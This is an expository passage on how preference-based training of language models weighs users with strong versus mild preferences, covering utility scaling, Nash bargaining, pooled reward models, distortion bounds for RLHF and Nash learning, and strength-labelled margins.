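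Whether that is acceptable depends on the reason for scaling. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three. Someone might believe that people's preferences really are equally strong once rescaled, which is hard to believe of Grace and Hugo. Someone might accept that Grace cares more but limit her influence for fairness, much as an election gives each person one vote. Or someone might think that there is no fact about who cares more, but that a shared decision still needs a common scale. A developer can defend unit vectors for either of the last two reasons, though choosing fairness means accepting that Grace loses something that matters a great deal to her.

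### Bargaining instead of adding

A group can also choose a compromise without first putting everybody's utilities on a common scale. The economist John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) … (uₙ − dₙ)

where dᵢ is what person i gets if there is no agreement, and nobody may end up below that level. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the best outcome stays the same. The formula needs no weights, although someone has to decide what happens without an agreement. For a shared assistant, the starting model's behaviour is a possible default.

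Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, prefers this approach because adding up rescaled utilities can leave a person worse off than no agreement would. In his example, two parties each get 0 if they don't cooperate, while another outcome gives the first party −1 and the second 3. Both parties' utilities have the same variance over the four outcomes, so variance scaling leaves their relative sizes unchanged. The sum then favours an agreement that the first party would refuse. The ranges are also equal, so relative utilitarianism gives the same result.

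Bargaining would also change the decision about Grace's assistant. Hugo and Ines would veto extra detail on its own, but each would accept it if every extra point of detail came with more than 0.75 points of extra humour. With one extra point of each, Grace gains 10 and the other two gain 0.2 each. But if the model can't become funnier, Grace gets no extra detail, no matter how badly she needs it.

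Nash's rule conflicts with the assumptions behind Harsanyi's theorem. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. If each values the item at 1 and going without it at 0, the product of their utilities is 0 whoever gets the item, while a coin toss gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Nash's rule therefore requires the toss. But an arbitrator who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms values the toss at the average of the two allocations, so the toss can't be better than both.

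Peitler instead sets each person's utility to 0 at the no-agreement outcome and to 1 at their best available outcome, then adds up the utilities. This is relative utilitarianism restricted to agreements that leave nobody worse off. Under this rule, both allocations and the coin toss are equally good. Peitler accepts that people may value a public coin toss because it treats them alike, but argues that their utilities should include this preference about the procedure directly. Someone who thinks a fair chance matters in itself will still side with Nash, and a language model can easily provide that chance by sampling its responses.

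Neither bargaining rule restores the information about preference strength that scaling to unit length removes. If all of Grace's utilities were a thousand times larger, including her utility for the default, each rule would choose the same outcome as before.

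## What a pooled reward model does with users who feel strongly

Adding up users' vectors, scaled or not, requires fitting a separate vector for each user, which most developers never do. They pool everybody's comparisons and fit a single reward model, as if one person had made all the choices. The fitted model gives users different weights, though nobody chooses them. Users who feel strongly count for much less than they would in a sum of unscaled vectors, and those who feel most strongly count for hardly more than they would if their vectors were scaled to unit length.

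### A mild majority and a desperate minority

*The Sign Estimator*, which proposes an alternative to the standard fit, illustrates the problem with an example in which 70% of users gain 1 from a new option and the other 30% lose M. The average gain is 0.7 − 0.3M, which is negative once M exceeds about 2.3.

Now suppose users choose between the new option and the old one according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a temperature of 1. The new option wins this share of the comparisons:

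0.7 σ(1) + 0.3 σ(−M)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. The first term alone is 0.512, so the new option wins more than half the time no matter how large M is. A reward model fitted to these choices must therefore give the new option a positive reward.

| Loss to each minority user (M) | Average gain | Share of comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
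| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

Users who lose 3 already reject the option 95% of the time, so users who lose 100 can reject it only slightly more often. A population in which everybody gained 0.047 would produce the same win rate as the one in the last row, so no number of pooled comparisons could tell the two apart. If fewer than about 68% of users gained 1, however, a large enough M would make the reward negative.

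### How much a strong user counts

The same ceiling applies when responses have several attributes. Let d be the difference between two responses' attribute scores, and let wₖ be user k's preference vector, with the temperature still at 1. The pooled fit ŵ maximises the likelihood of all the choices together. With plenty of data, and equally many comparisons from each of n users, it satisfies

E[d σ(ŵ·d)] = (1/n) Σₖ E[d σ(wₖ·d)]

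where E is the average over pairs of responses. If the entries of d are independent standard normal variables, a result called Stein's lemma turns E[d σ(w·d)] into w E[σ′(w·d)], where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. This gives

ŵ E[σ′(ŵ·d)] = (1/n) Σₖ wₖ E[σ′(wₖ·d)]

The fitted vector therefore points in the same direction as a weighted sum of the users' vectors, in which user k has weight E[σ′(wₖ·d)]. That weight is the average variance of the user's choices, because if someone picks A with probability p, the slope σ′ is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a binary choice. It is 0.25 for a user who picks at random, about 0.05 for one who picks A 95% of the time, and almost zero for one who is nearly certain.

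A long vector thus gets a small weight. To see which effect wins, note that for a user whose vector has length s, w·d is distributed like sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The length of that user's contribution to the sum is s E[σ′(sZ)], which a direct calculation gives as follows:

| Length of the user's vector (s) | Weight, E[σ′(sZ)] | Contribution, s E[σ′(sZ)] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
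| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

The weight falls toward zero as the user's vector gets longer, but the contribution levels off at 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. A user with a long vector is unsure only about pairs that are nearly tied. Doubling the length halves the share of such pairs, which cancels the effect of the extra length.

A user of length 10 therefore counts only about 1.9 times as much as a user of length 1, despite caring ten times as much. Increasing the length to 100 adds less than 2%. Among weak users, pooling keeps differences in strength almost intact, since a user of length 0.5 counts more than nine times as much as one of length 0.05. Pooling is thus close to scaling to unit length for strong users, but not for weak ones. For anyone who favours equal scales because they give users an equal say, pooling achieves only part of that,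 because it limits the influence of strong users without raising that of nearly indifferent ones.

The relevant length depends on the temperature and the typical gap between responses. Suppose scores differ by about 10 points on each attribute and both Ana and Ben have a temperature of 10. Ana's vector (4, −3) then has a relevant length of 5, and Ben's (0.4, −0.3) has 0.5. Their contributions are 0.38 and 0.12, so Ana counts 3.2 times as much as Ben instead of ten times. Since choices reveal only w/τ, someone who cared no more than Ben but read very carefully would approach the same ceiling.

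Pooling also changes the decision that Grace, Hugo and Ines face about detail and humour. If their vectors are already in these units, Grace's (10, 0) has a weight of 0.19 relative to the others' (−0.6, 0.8), up from 0.10 under unit length, which is enough for an extra point of detail to pass. But a point of detail is worth only 0.44 points of humour in the pooled model, compared with 5.5 in the sum of the original vectors. With four users like Hugo instead of two, detail would have a negative weight in the pooled model, although its weight in the original sum would still be 7.6. Grace could not reverse this by caring more, because her contribution can never exceed 0.40 and the four opponents contribute 0.50 between them.

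### The sign estimator

The alternative in *The Sign Estimator* uses the same pooled comparisons but fits them differently. The standard fit tries to match the probability of each choice. The sign estimator looks for the unit vector that predicts the winner correctly as often as possible:

θ̂ = the unit vector θ that maximises Σᵢ zᵢ sign(θ·dᵢ)

As before, zᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on which response the person chose, and sign(θ·dᵢ) is 1 or −1 depending on which response θ scores higher. How much higher θ scores the winner makes no difference.

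It may seem odd that discarding the margins helps to recover how strongly people feel. Suppose half of all users have the vector (2, −1) and half have (0, 1), so the average is (1, 0). The share of users who choose A is above one half when

σ(2d₁ − d₂) + σ(d₂) > 1

Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), this holds exactly when the sum of the two utility differences is positive, that is, when d₁ > 0. The majority therefore always picks the response with more of the first attribute, which is also the one the average vector scores higher. A unit vector that predicts every majority choice must be (1, 0).

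The standard fit to the same population points 13 degrees away from (1, 0), because the users with the longer vector get less weight. Scaling each vector to unit length before adding gives an error of 32 degrees. The sign estimator recovers the direction of the average of the unscaled vectors, so in this example the users with stronger preferences get their full influence. It doesn't recover the length of that average, so a developer still has to decide how far to move the model.

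The proof assumes that for every user whose vector differs from the average, another user's vector differs by the same amount in the opposite direction. The two differences cancel in the majority vote, as they do above. A normal distribution of vectors has this symmetry. The proof also needs the comparisons to include enough nearly tied pairs, because those pairs determine the direction exactly.

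A population is not symmetric when a small minority with strong preferences faces a large majority with mild ones. In the opening example, the new option wins 51.2% of the comparisons when M is 100, so the sign estimator favours it too, although it lowers average utility by 29.3. The estimator corrects the weights in a symmetric population, but it cannot detect that one side of a lopsided disagreement has far more at stake.

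It also needs more data. Its error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. The count of correct predictions jumps whenever θ crosses a tie, which makes it hard to maximise, and the general problem is NP-hard. The researchers therefore replace the sign function with a smooth curve and make it steeper as training proceeds. They can't use the usual logistic loss, because that would produce the standard fit again.

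To test the method, the researchers simulated 200 people using real answers to a survey of about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini received a summary of each person's answers and estimated how likely that person was to prefer one response over another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a utility vector with 2,880 entries to each simulated person's probabilities and treated the average of these vectors as the truth. They then generated single choices and tried to recover the average vector's direction from those choices.

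With 200,000 comparisons, the standard fit was off by 63 degrees and the sign estimator by 41 degrees. The standard fit disagreed with the true average on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. Exaggerating the differences between the personas made both methods worse but widened the gap between them. At the highest setting, the standard fit was off by 74 degrees and the sign estimator by 50. The sign estimator also beat a method that used annotators' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. The personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the gain doesn't depend on meeting it exactly.

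An error of 41 degrees is still large, since two unrelated vectors would be about 90 degrees apart. The test also treated consistency as strength of preference, because the length of each persona's vector came from how decisive GPT-4o-mini expected that persona's choices to be. A later version adds tests on real human feedback, where the sign estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard fit.

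### Pooling as a Borda count

If we don't assume that utilities are weighted sums, the pooled reward model follows the Borda rule, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Here, a response's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a response drawn at random from the candidates.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Assume unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any reward r. At the best fit, no small change to the reward of a response y can improve the likelihood, which requires

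Borda(y) = average over candidates z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which discards even the size of the majority. Training then ranks responses by Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each one beats, instead of by Borda score.

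A Borda score rewards broad acceptability. Someone who would be devastated by a response can't lower its score any more than someone who is merely certain to reject it. The score also depends on how often each competing response appears in the data. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. If all three appear equally often, B has the highest Borda score because it beats C so often. If C makes up only 5% of the candidates, A has the highest score, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

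Wojtowicz and colleagues compare the pooled model to a lottery that draws one annotator for each request and follows that person's choice. The two have the same average effect on each user if utilities are weighted sums and the model faces the same mix of requests in training and in use. An annotator who supplies twice as many labels is twice as likely to be drawn. When annotators choose without error, only the side they take matters, and nobody can gain by exaggerating.

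That protection can reduce average utility to an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable. The worst cases again involve a few people who care strongly about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such pattern in their four datasets, where drawing an annotator at random lost only a limited fraction of the achievable utility.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

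*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the worst case is using distortion. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always does as well as if it knew everybody's utilities, and a distortion of 5 would mean users may get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

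They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Unlike relative utilitarianism, this doesn't require everyone to use the whole range, so a user who hardly cares can have utilities between 0 and 0.01. They also assume that all users have the same choice temperature, which sets aside the problem of telling whether a user wants something strongly or just chooses consistently.

If the chance of choosing a response rose in a straight line with the utility difference, pooled win rates would reveal average utility differences exactly. The loss comes from the curve of the logistic function, which flattens as the difference grows. A small gain therefore changes a choice more, per unit of utility, than a large gain does. Gölz and colleagues express the size of this effect as

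K = [1 / (4τ)] / [σ(1/τ) − 1/2]

The numerator is the slope of the choice curve where the utilities are equal, and the denominator is its average slope from that point to the largest possible utility difference. They prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below K if each user supplies only one comparison and there may be many candidate responses.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons contain no information. If τ is 0.1, for example, about 4.8% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The small group chooses A almost every time and the large group leans slightly against it, so A wins exactly half of its comparisons overall. The other responses split evenly against each other because every user is indifferent between them.

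Response A has an average utility of 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of each other response. Yet in every comparison in the data, the two responses are equally likely to be preferred. The data would look the same if A swapped places with any other response, so no method can do better than guess which one is best, even with a million more users.

Two comparisons from the same user would help. Someone who has chosen A once is more likely to belong to the small group, and if their choices are independent given their utilities, they will choose A over a different rival 52.5% of the time. That small excess distinguishes A from the other options, but the developer can see it only by recording which comparisons came from the same person. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences under some further assumptions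 about its structure. Standard RLHF treats every comparison as if it came from a different person, so it gains nothing from having two per user.

One method achieves the lowest possible distortion. Nash learning from human feedback skips the reward model and treats training as a game between two language models, each trying to write responses that people prefer to the other's. At the equilibrium, no permitted rival wins more than half the time on average. To see why this limits the loss, take any responses X and Y with utilities u(X) and u(Y) between 0 and 1. The chance that a user chooses X over Y satisfies

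P(X over Y) − 1/2 ≤ u(X) / (4τ) − [σ(1/τ) − 1/2] u(Y)

Let X come from the Nash-trained model and Y from the best permitted model. The Nash-trained model wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side is not negative on average. The right-hand side can't be negative on average either, and rearranging that average shows that the best permitted model's average utility is at most K times the Nash-trained model's.

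Without a KL penalty, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda score. The corresponding proof needs this kind of bound twice, once to relate the winner to the typical candidate and once to relate it to the best response, so it shows only that RLHF's distortion is at most K².

| Choice temperature (τ) | Chance of choosing correctly when utilities differ by 1 | Distortion of Nash learning (K) | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty (K²) |
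|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about 1/τ when the temperature τ is small, twice that of Nash learning. The exact value lies somewhere between that figure and the upper limit.

Both methods do worse as people choose more consistently. When choices are noisy, how often people make mistakes shows how much they care, but someone who never errs reveals only a ranking. Cleaner labels could therefore make the worst case worse, although they make it easier to learn which response each person prefers. Nash learning doesn't help the minority in the opening example either, because with two options and no penalty, it chooses whichever wins more than half of the comparisons.

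### When the comparisons come from somewhere else

RLHF's guarantee weakens when training must keep the model close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with 1/τ, while Nash learning's stays at K.

An example with three responses and τ = 0.1 shows how. For 99.97% of users, A is worth 0.1, B is worth nothing and C is worth 1. For the other 0.03%, B is worth 1 and A and C are worth nothing. On average, A is more than 300 times as good as B. Suppose C appears in the data 20,000 times as often as A or B, so that nearly all the comparisons involving A or B are against C. A beats C 0.027% of the time, but B beats C 0.035% of the time, so the reward model ranks B above A.

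The flat part of the choice curve also causes this error. Most users prefer A to B, but when the alternative is C, that preference raises their chance of choosing A by less than 0.01 percentage points. The tiny group that loves B has a larger effect. Direct comparisons would reveal the error, since A beats B 73% of the time, but the data contain hardly any.

This would do little harm if the model could write C, which has the highest reward and is also the best response on average. But suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C, and training can move it only far enough to settle on A or B. It will settle on B, and users will get less than one three-hundredth of the average utility that A would have given them.

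Gölz and colleagues left open whether RLHF could fail this badly when the comparisons involve responses like those the starting model writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can't, at least for a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. If the comparison data and the starting model have the same distribution of responses, the distortion is at most a constant times 1/τ, which is the best possible apart from the constant. If the distributions differ, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to B/τ in a representative range of penalty strengths, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the starting model.

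B grows with the logarithm of the mismatch, so a thousandfold mismatch gives a B of 6.9 and a millionfold mismatch gives 13.8, only twice as much. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* therefore calls the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The three-response example shows this. If the starting model wrote C once in a million responses, ordinary RLHF under the same limit would raise C's share to between 6% and 7%, and average utility would be about 0.11, close to the best achievable 0.13. RLHF would fall short of the best achievable utility by a factor of 300 only if C's starting probability were something like 10⁻²⁰⁰. The exponential result is therefore a weak argument against RLHF in general, but a good reason to collect comparisons of responses from the model a developer is about to train.

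Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited, even at a fixed temperature, when some responses are paired more often than chance would produce. They point out that Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of pooled model to its votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. The model at the top of such a ranking need not be the one that gives users the most utility on average.

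### Guarantees for separate groups

A group of users can do badly even when the average is good. One remedy is to let the model respond differently to different groups. If half of users value only A and half value only B, any single distribution of responses gives users, on average, at most half the utility they could have. A model with information about which group each user belongs to can give everyone their favourite.

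*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that the developer names in advance, such as beginners and people who use the model for work. Training a separate model for each group would be easy if the groups didn't overlap. But a beginner who uses the model for work belongs to both groups and can receive only one response. Training a model for every combination of groups would split the data into too many pieces.

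The method Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback instead keeps a distribution of responses for each group. It combines the distributions of all the groups a user belongs to and updates them using that user's single comparison. With enough data, each group's distortion relative to the best single distribution for that group is at most K. The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

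Brodkey and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for groups whose members want similar things. Once sampling error is negligible, the group's average utility falls short of its benchmark by at most

(K − 1) × (average utility if everyone got their own favourite − benchmark)

The benchmark is the average utility from the best single distribution for the group. Suppose it is 0.80, and giving each member a personal favourite would raise the average to 0.82. At τ = 0.2, the loss is at most 1.53 × 0.02, or about 0.03, so the group's distortion is at most 1.04, far below the general limit of 2.53. If all members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the loss is zero.

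This helps users with strong preferences if the developer can identify a group that shares their needs. If Grace belongs to a group of carers who all want full instructions, the model can provide them without working out whether the carers want them more than other people want jokes. In a mixed group, a minority with strong preferences can still lose to a majority with mild ones. If nothing the developer knows about users predicts what they want, the groups don't help, and K remains the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user.

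Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. By averaging the ratings, they gave an extra point from one person the same weight as an extra point from another.

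## Asking annotators to rate how much better a response is

When comparisons are pooled, a majority with mild preferences can outvote a minority with very strong ones, partly because every choice counts the same. One remedy is to ask annotators how much better the preferred response is. Annotators then report the strength of their preferences directly, but their ratings help only if training uses them well and different people mean similar things by them.

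### Strength labels and margins

Meta collected such reports for the models described in *Llama 2* (2023). Its annotators chose the better of two responses and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta then trained its reward models with the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where r is the reward model's score, σ is the logistic function and m is a margin that depends on the label. One version set m to 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four labels. As *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train language models, recounts, the aim was to make the scores differ more when the responses differ more.

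Suppose the reward model currently scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one. If the label is "negligibly better", the loss is 0.13 and training barely changes the scores. If the label is "significantly better", the lead is 1 point short of the margin m and the loss is 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap, 1 − σ(2 − m), rises from 0.12 to 0.73, so training widens the gap more strongly.

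The margin also changes the gap that training converges to. If 90% of annotators prefer A to B, the ordinary loss gives a gap of 2.2. If everyone also marks their choice as "slightly better", the gap becomes 3.1, and if everyone marks it as "significantly better", it becomes 5.1. The labels therefore add information beyond the 90% figure.

These ratings can help the reward model account for a minority with strong preferences. In the earlier example, 70% of users gain 1 from a new option and 30% lose 10, yet the pooled reward model gives the option a reward of 0.05. If the majority always answers "slightly better" and the minority "significantly better", the margin loss correctly makes the reward negative, at about −0.33. But "significantly better" is the top label, so a user who loses 100 gives the same answer as one who loses 10. If 10% of users lose 100 and the rest gain 1, the option still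 gets a positive reward, although it lowers average utility by 9.1.

Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate on pairs where one response was clearly better, and that a larger margin helped further. Accuracy here is how often the model scores the preferred response higher, so it doesn't measure whether the gaps between scores are the right size.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) compares several ways of using strength labels on the same data. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses on a scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. The researchers trained reward models with the ordinary loss, the margin loss and a new scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength label.

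Scaling has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times in the data. It doesn't change which gap fits the data best, so in the example with 90% agreement the gap stays at 2.2 whatever the label. Scaling matters when the model can't fit every pair, because training then favours the strongly labelled ones. The table gives each model's score on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses first.

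| Loss | Trained from scratch | Started from a model that predicts helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The labels improved the score by about one point at best. One reason may be that they repeat what ordinary ratings show. The same annotators had rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the difference between those ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength labels. A model trained only to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0.

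Annotators also disagreed a lot about direction and strength. Their agreement was 0.489, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count most. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues therefore averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged about zero. This raised agreement to 0.878, but it can also exclude the people whose strong feelings the labels were meant to record. If three annotators find response 1 slightly better and a fourth finds response 2 much better, the fourth's label is discarded. The remaining label describes how strongly a typical annotator feels about the pair, so it can't show that Grace cares more than Hugo.

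Hong, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to do without strength labels in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Their method learns a separate scale for each pair, which widens the reward gap when preferences are clear and narrows it when they are ambiguous. With scales between 0.1 and 5, a pair that people judge the same way 95% of the time could get a gap of 14.7 instead of 2.9, while a 60% pair could get 0.04 instead of 0.41. This makes the reward model more flexible, but it assumes that consistent choices are strong ones. Strength labels are useful because they can avoid this assumption.

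### Replacing hand-picked margins

The phrase "significantly better" doesn't imply a margin of 3, or a margin three times as large as the one for "slightly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that developers choose these numbers without any model of how people choose labels, and must choose again whenever the labels change. They propose learning the boundaries between labels from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method.

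The model adds random noise to the reward gap between two responses, and the label depends on which interval the result falls into. Suppose "slightly better" starts at 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3, and the reward gap is 2. The model then predicts "much better" 27% of the time, "better" 35% and "slightly better" 20%. In the remaining 18% of cases, the annotator sees no difference or prefers the other response. Training adjusts the rewards and the boundaries together to make the observed labels as likely as possible.

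The boundaries come from the data, but the unit of reward is still a problem. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model fits every label correctly, multiplying all its rewards and boundaries by a number above one always improves the fit, so they penalise large boundaries. Ana's perfectly consistent choices raised the same problem. When labels are noisy, the noise sets the unit, so a large reward gap can still reflect careful labelling rather than a strong preference.

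The researchers trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two HelpSteer datasets and tested each on two benchmarks. The version that treats both directions of preference symmetrically had the best average score in 7 of the 12 combinations, and methods with hand-picked numbers scored best in four. On 448 held-out pairs, the symmetric version predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. When the researchers fitted boundaries to reward models already trained with hand-picked numbers, the best results were 16% and 49%. Learning the boundaries during training clearly helps a model predict strength, though the predictions are still rough.

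The researchers also found that when the new model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the wrong response 0.5 higher on average, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary reward model. They conclude that the new model's mistakes are much less severe. But the two models' rewards are in different units, and the penalty on large boundaries keeps the new model's rewards small, so some of the improvement may be only a change of scale.

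Shifting the strength labels by one level barely changed the benchmark scores, because the learned boundaries adjusted. So it should do little harm if all annotators are a little too generous, but differences between annotators remain a problem because they all share one set of boundaries. If Ben saves "much better" for cases where the other response is terrible, while Ana uses it freely, the model will score Ben's preferences as weaker.

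### Asking which preference is stronger

Annotators can also report how strong a preference is without using a rating scale. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing an annotator two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. Lange and Alt based their theories of cardinal utility on the same kind of judgement in the 1930s.

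During training, the reward gap in the weaker comparison becomes the margin for the stronger one. If the weaker gap is 1.2 and the stronger is 0.8, training widens the stronger gap, pushing less hard once it passes 1.2. The method holds the weaker gap fixed during this step, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by shrinking or reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues also cap the margin, because training was unstable without a cap.

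The two comparisons can involve different prompts, so Ana could report that a better answer about mixing medicines matters more to her than a better name for her cat. Normalising rewards separately for each prompt removes this information. But Ana can only compare her own preferences, so her answers can't show whether she cares more than Ben.

The experiments used scores from language models in place of human judgements. The researchers trained a small Llama model with DPO on UltraFeedback and derived the answers about strength from the gaps between its scores. The new method, with randomly matched comparisons, won 62.4% of contests against ordinary DPO, according to a larger reward model. The win rate was 61.3% when the score gaps were used directly as margins, so the simpler yes-or-no answers did at least as well. When GPT-4.1 answered the questions for a sample of 5,000 preferences, the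 win rates were 62.2% and 56.9%, respectively.

GPT-4.1's answers matched the order of the score gaps 75% of the time, excluding ties. No people answered such questions in these experiments, so it is uncertain whether human annotators would find them easier than a rating scale.

Accuracy can rise even when the answers about strength carry no information. In another version, where each comparison served equally often as the stronger one, accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 71% to 80%. But replacing the answers about strength with random ones, as a control, raised accuracy slightly further, so the gain probably came from how often each comparison appeared in training. When comparisons were matched randomly, random answers made the results worse, as expected if the real answers carry useful information.

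### Margins for prompts of different difficulty

"Better" may be a precise judgement about a sum and a vague one about a poem. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep hand-picked margins but add a scale q for each prompt, which is larger where judgements seem less certain. They compare two places to put it:

gap / q − m  or  (gap − m) / q

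The loss penalises a pair more as this number falls. With a gap of 2, a margin of 1 and a scale of 2, the left-hand formula gives 0 and the right-hand one gives 0.5. When a prompt is less certain, the left-hand formula requires a wider gap to satisfy the same label, while the right-hand one keeps the required gap the same but reduces the penalty for missing it.

A developer can't separate the reward gap from a prompt's scale using choices alone. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a developer who also knows the margins can separate them under the right-hand formula, but only if no set of values for the responses would reproduce every margin. Suppose someone prefers A to B by a margin of 1, and B to C by the same margin. If the margin between A and C is 2, the values 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all three margins, and the developer still can't find the scale. If it is 3, no values reproduce all three,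 and the developer can find the scale.

Most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses, so Khorasani and colleagues can't use this result to find a scale for each prompt. Instead, they train a small network to predict the scale from features of the prompt, limiting it to between 0.5 and 2. The network learns from how well other models, trained without that prompt, satisfy the margins. They warn that the predicted scale may reflect difficult tasks or errors in those models as well as uncertain annotators.

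They also tried dividing each response's log-probability ratio by its length, so that long responses didn't distort the comparison. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with each method beat the DPO version, as judged by a reward model.

| Method | 400 prompts | 800 further prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margins and a learned scale, (gap − m) / q | 59.4% | 55.8% |
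| Margins and length adjustment | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| SimPO, which adjusts for length but ignores strength labels | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Margins, length adjustment and a learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The full method did best, and the learned scale accounts for more than half of its lead over DPO on the 800 prompts. The contribution of the strength labels is less clear, because without the learned scale, margins with length adjustment did slightly worse on those prompts than SimPO, which doesn't use the labels. MixDPO, which lets preference strength vary without measuring it, won only 50% and 48%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

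### Why a shared scale doesn't make people comparable

All these methods treat a label as meaning the same thing whoever gives it, and a finer scale doesn't fix this. Suppose Ana rates response A at 40 out of 100 and response B at 60, while Ben rates them 50 and 52. If we average their ratings, Ana contributes ten times as much as Ben to the gap between A and B.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that such averages lack a justification. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can justify averaging one person's ratings, but it doesn't fix each person's unit or zero point. One rater may keep to scores between 0 and 10 and another to scores between 90 and 100, and giving both the same 0-to-100 scale doesn't make them use the same units. Converting each person's ratings to standard deviations from their own average doesn't necessarily help either.

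A 2003 paper by Craig Boutilier gives a sufficient condition, which is that everyone agrees on which outcomes are best and worst and on the utility of each. A developer can approximate this in translation by showing every rater a correct and an incorrect version. This doesn't work for stories or open-ended chat, where people disagree about what would be ideal.

Even where shared endpoints work, they have the same weakness as relative utilitarianism. If Ana needs a translation for a court case and Ben is only curious, scoring a perfect version 100 and a useless one 0 for both of them hides how much more the quality matters to Ana.

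Scales with only a few points can also rank systems in the wrong order. If a rater rounds utilities up to the next whole number, system X, which always writes texts worth 2.1, always scores 3. System Y writes texts worth 2 half the time and 3 the other half, so its average utility and average score are both 2.5. Y is better on average, but X gets the higher average rating. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore recommend continuous scales, which avoid the rounding but don't remove the difference between Ana and Ben.

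### Correcting for each rater

PRISM contains conversations with language models in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses on a 100-point scale. Because it records who gave each rating, researchers can measure how people's use of the scale differs. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models each person's ratings as

rating = α × reward + β + error

where the reward comes from one model trained on everybody's preferences. The offset β is high for a generous rater. The slope α is how many points the rating rises when the reward rises by one. If the reward model scores B 2 points above A, a slope of 10 gives Ana's gap of 20 and a slope of 1 gives Ben's gap of 2.

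A slope and offset estimated from only a few ratings are unreliable, so Raj moves each rater's estimates towards the average for all raters, and further when they are less certain. If the variance of Ben's slope estimate equals the variance of slopes between people, his slope moves halfway to the average.

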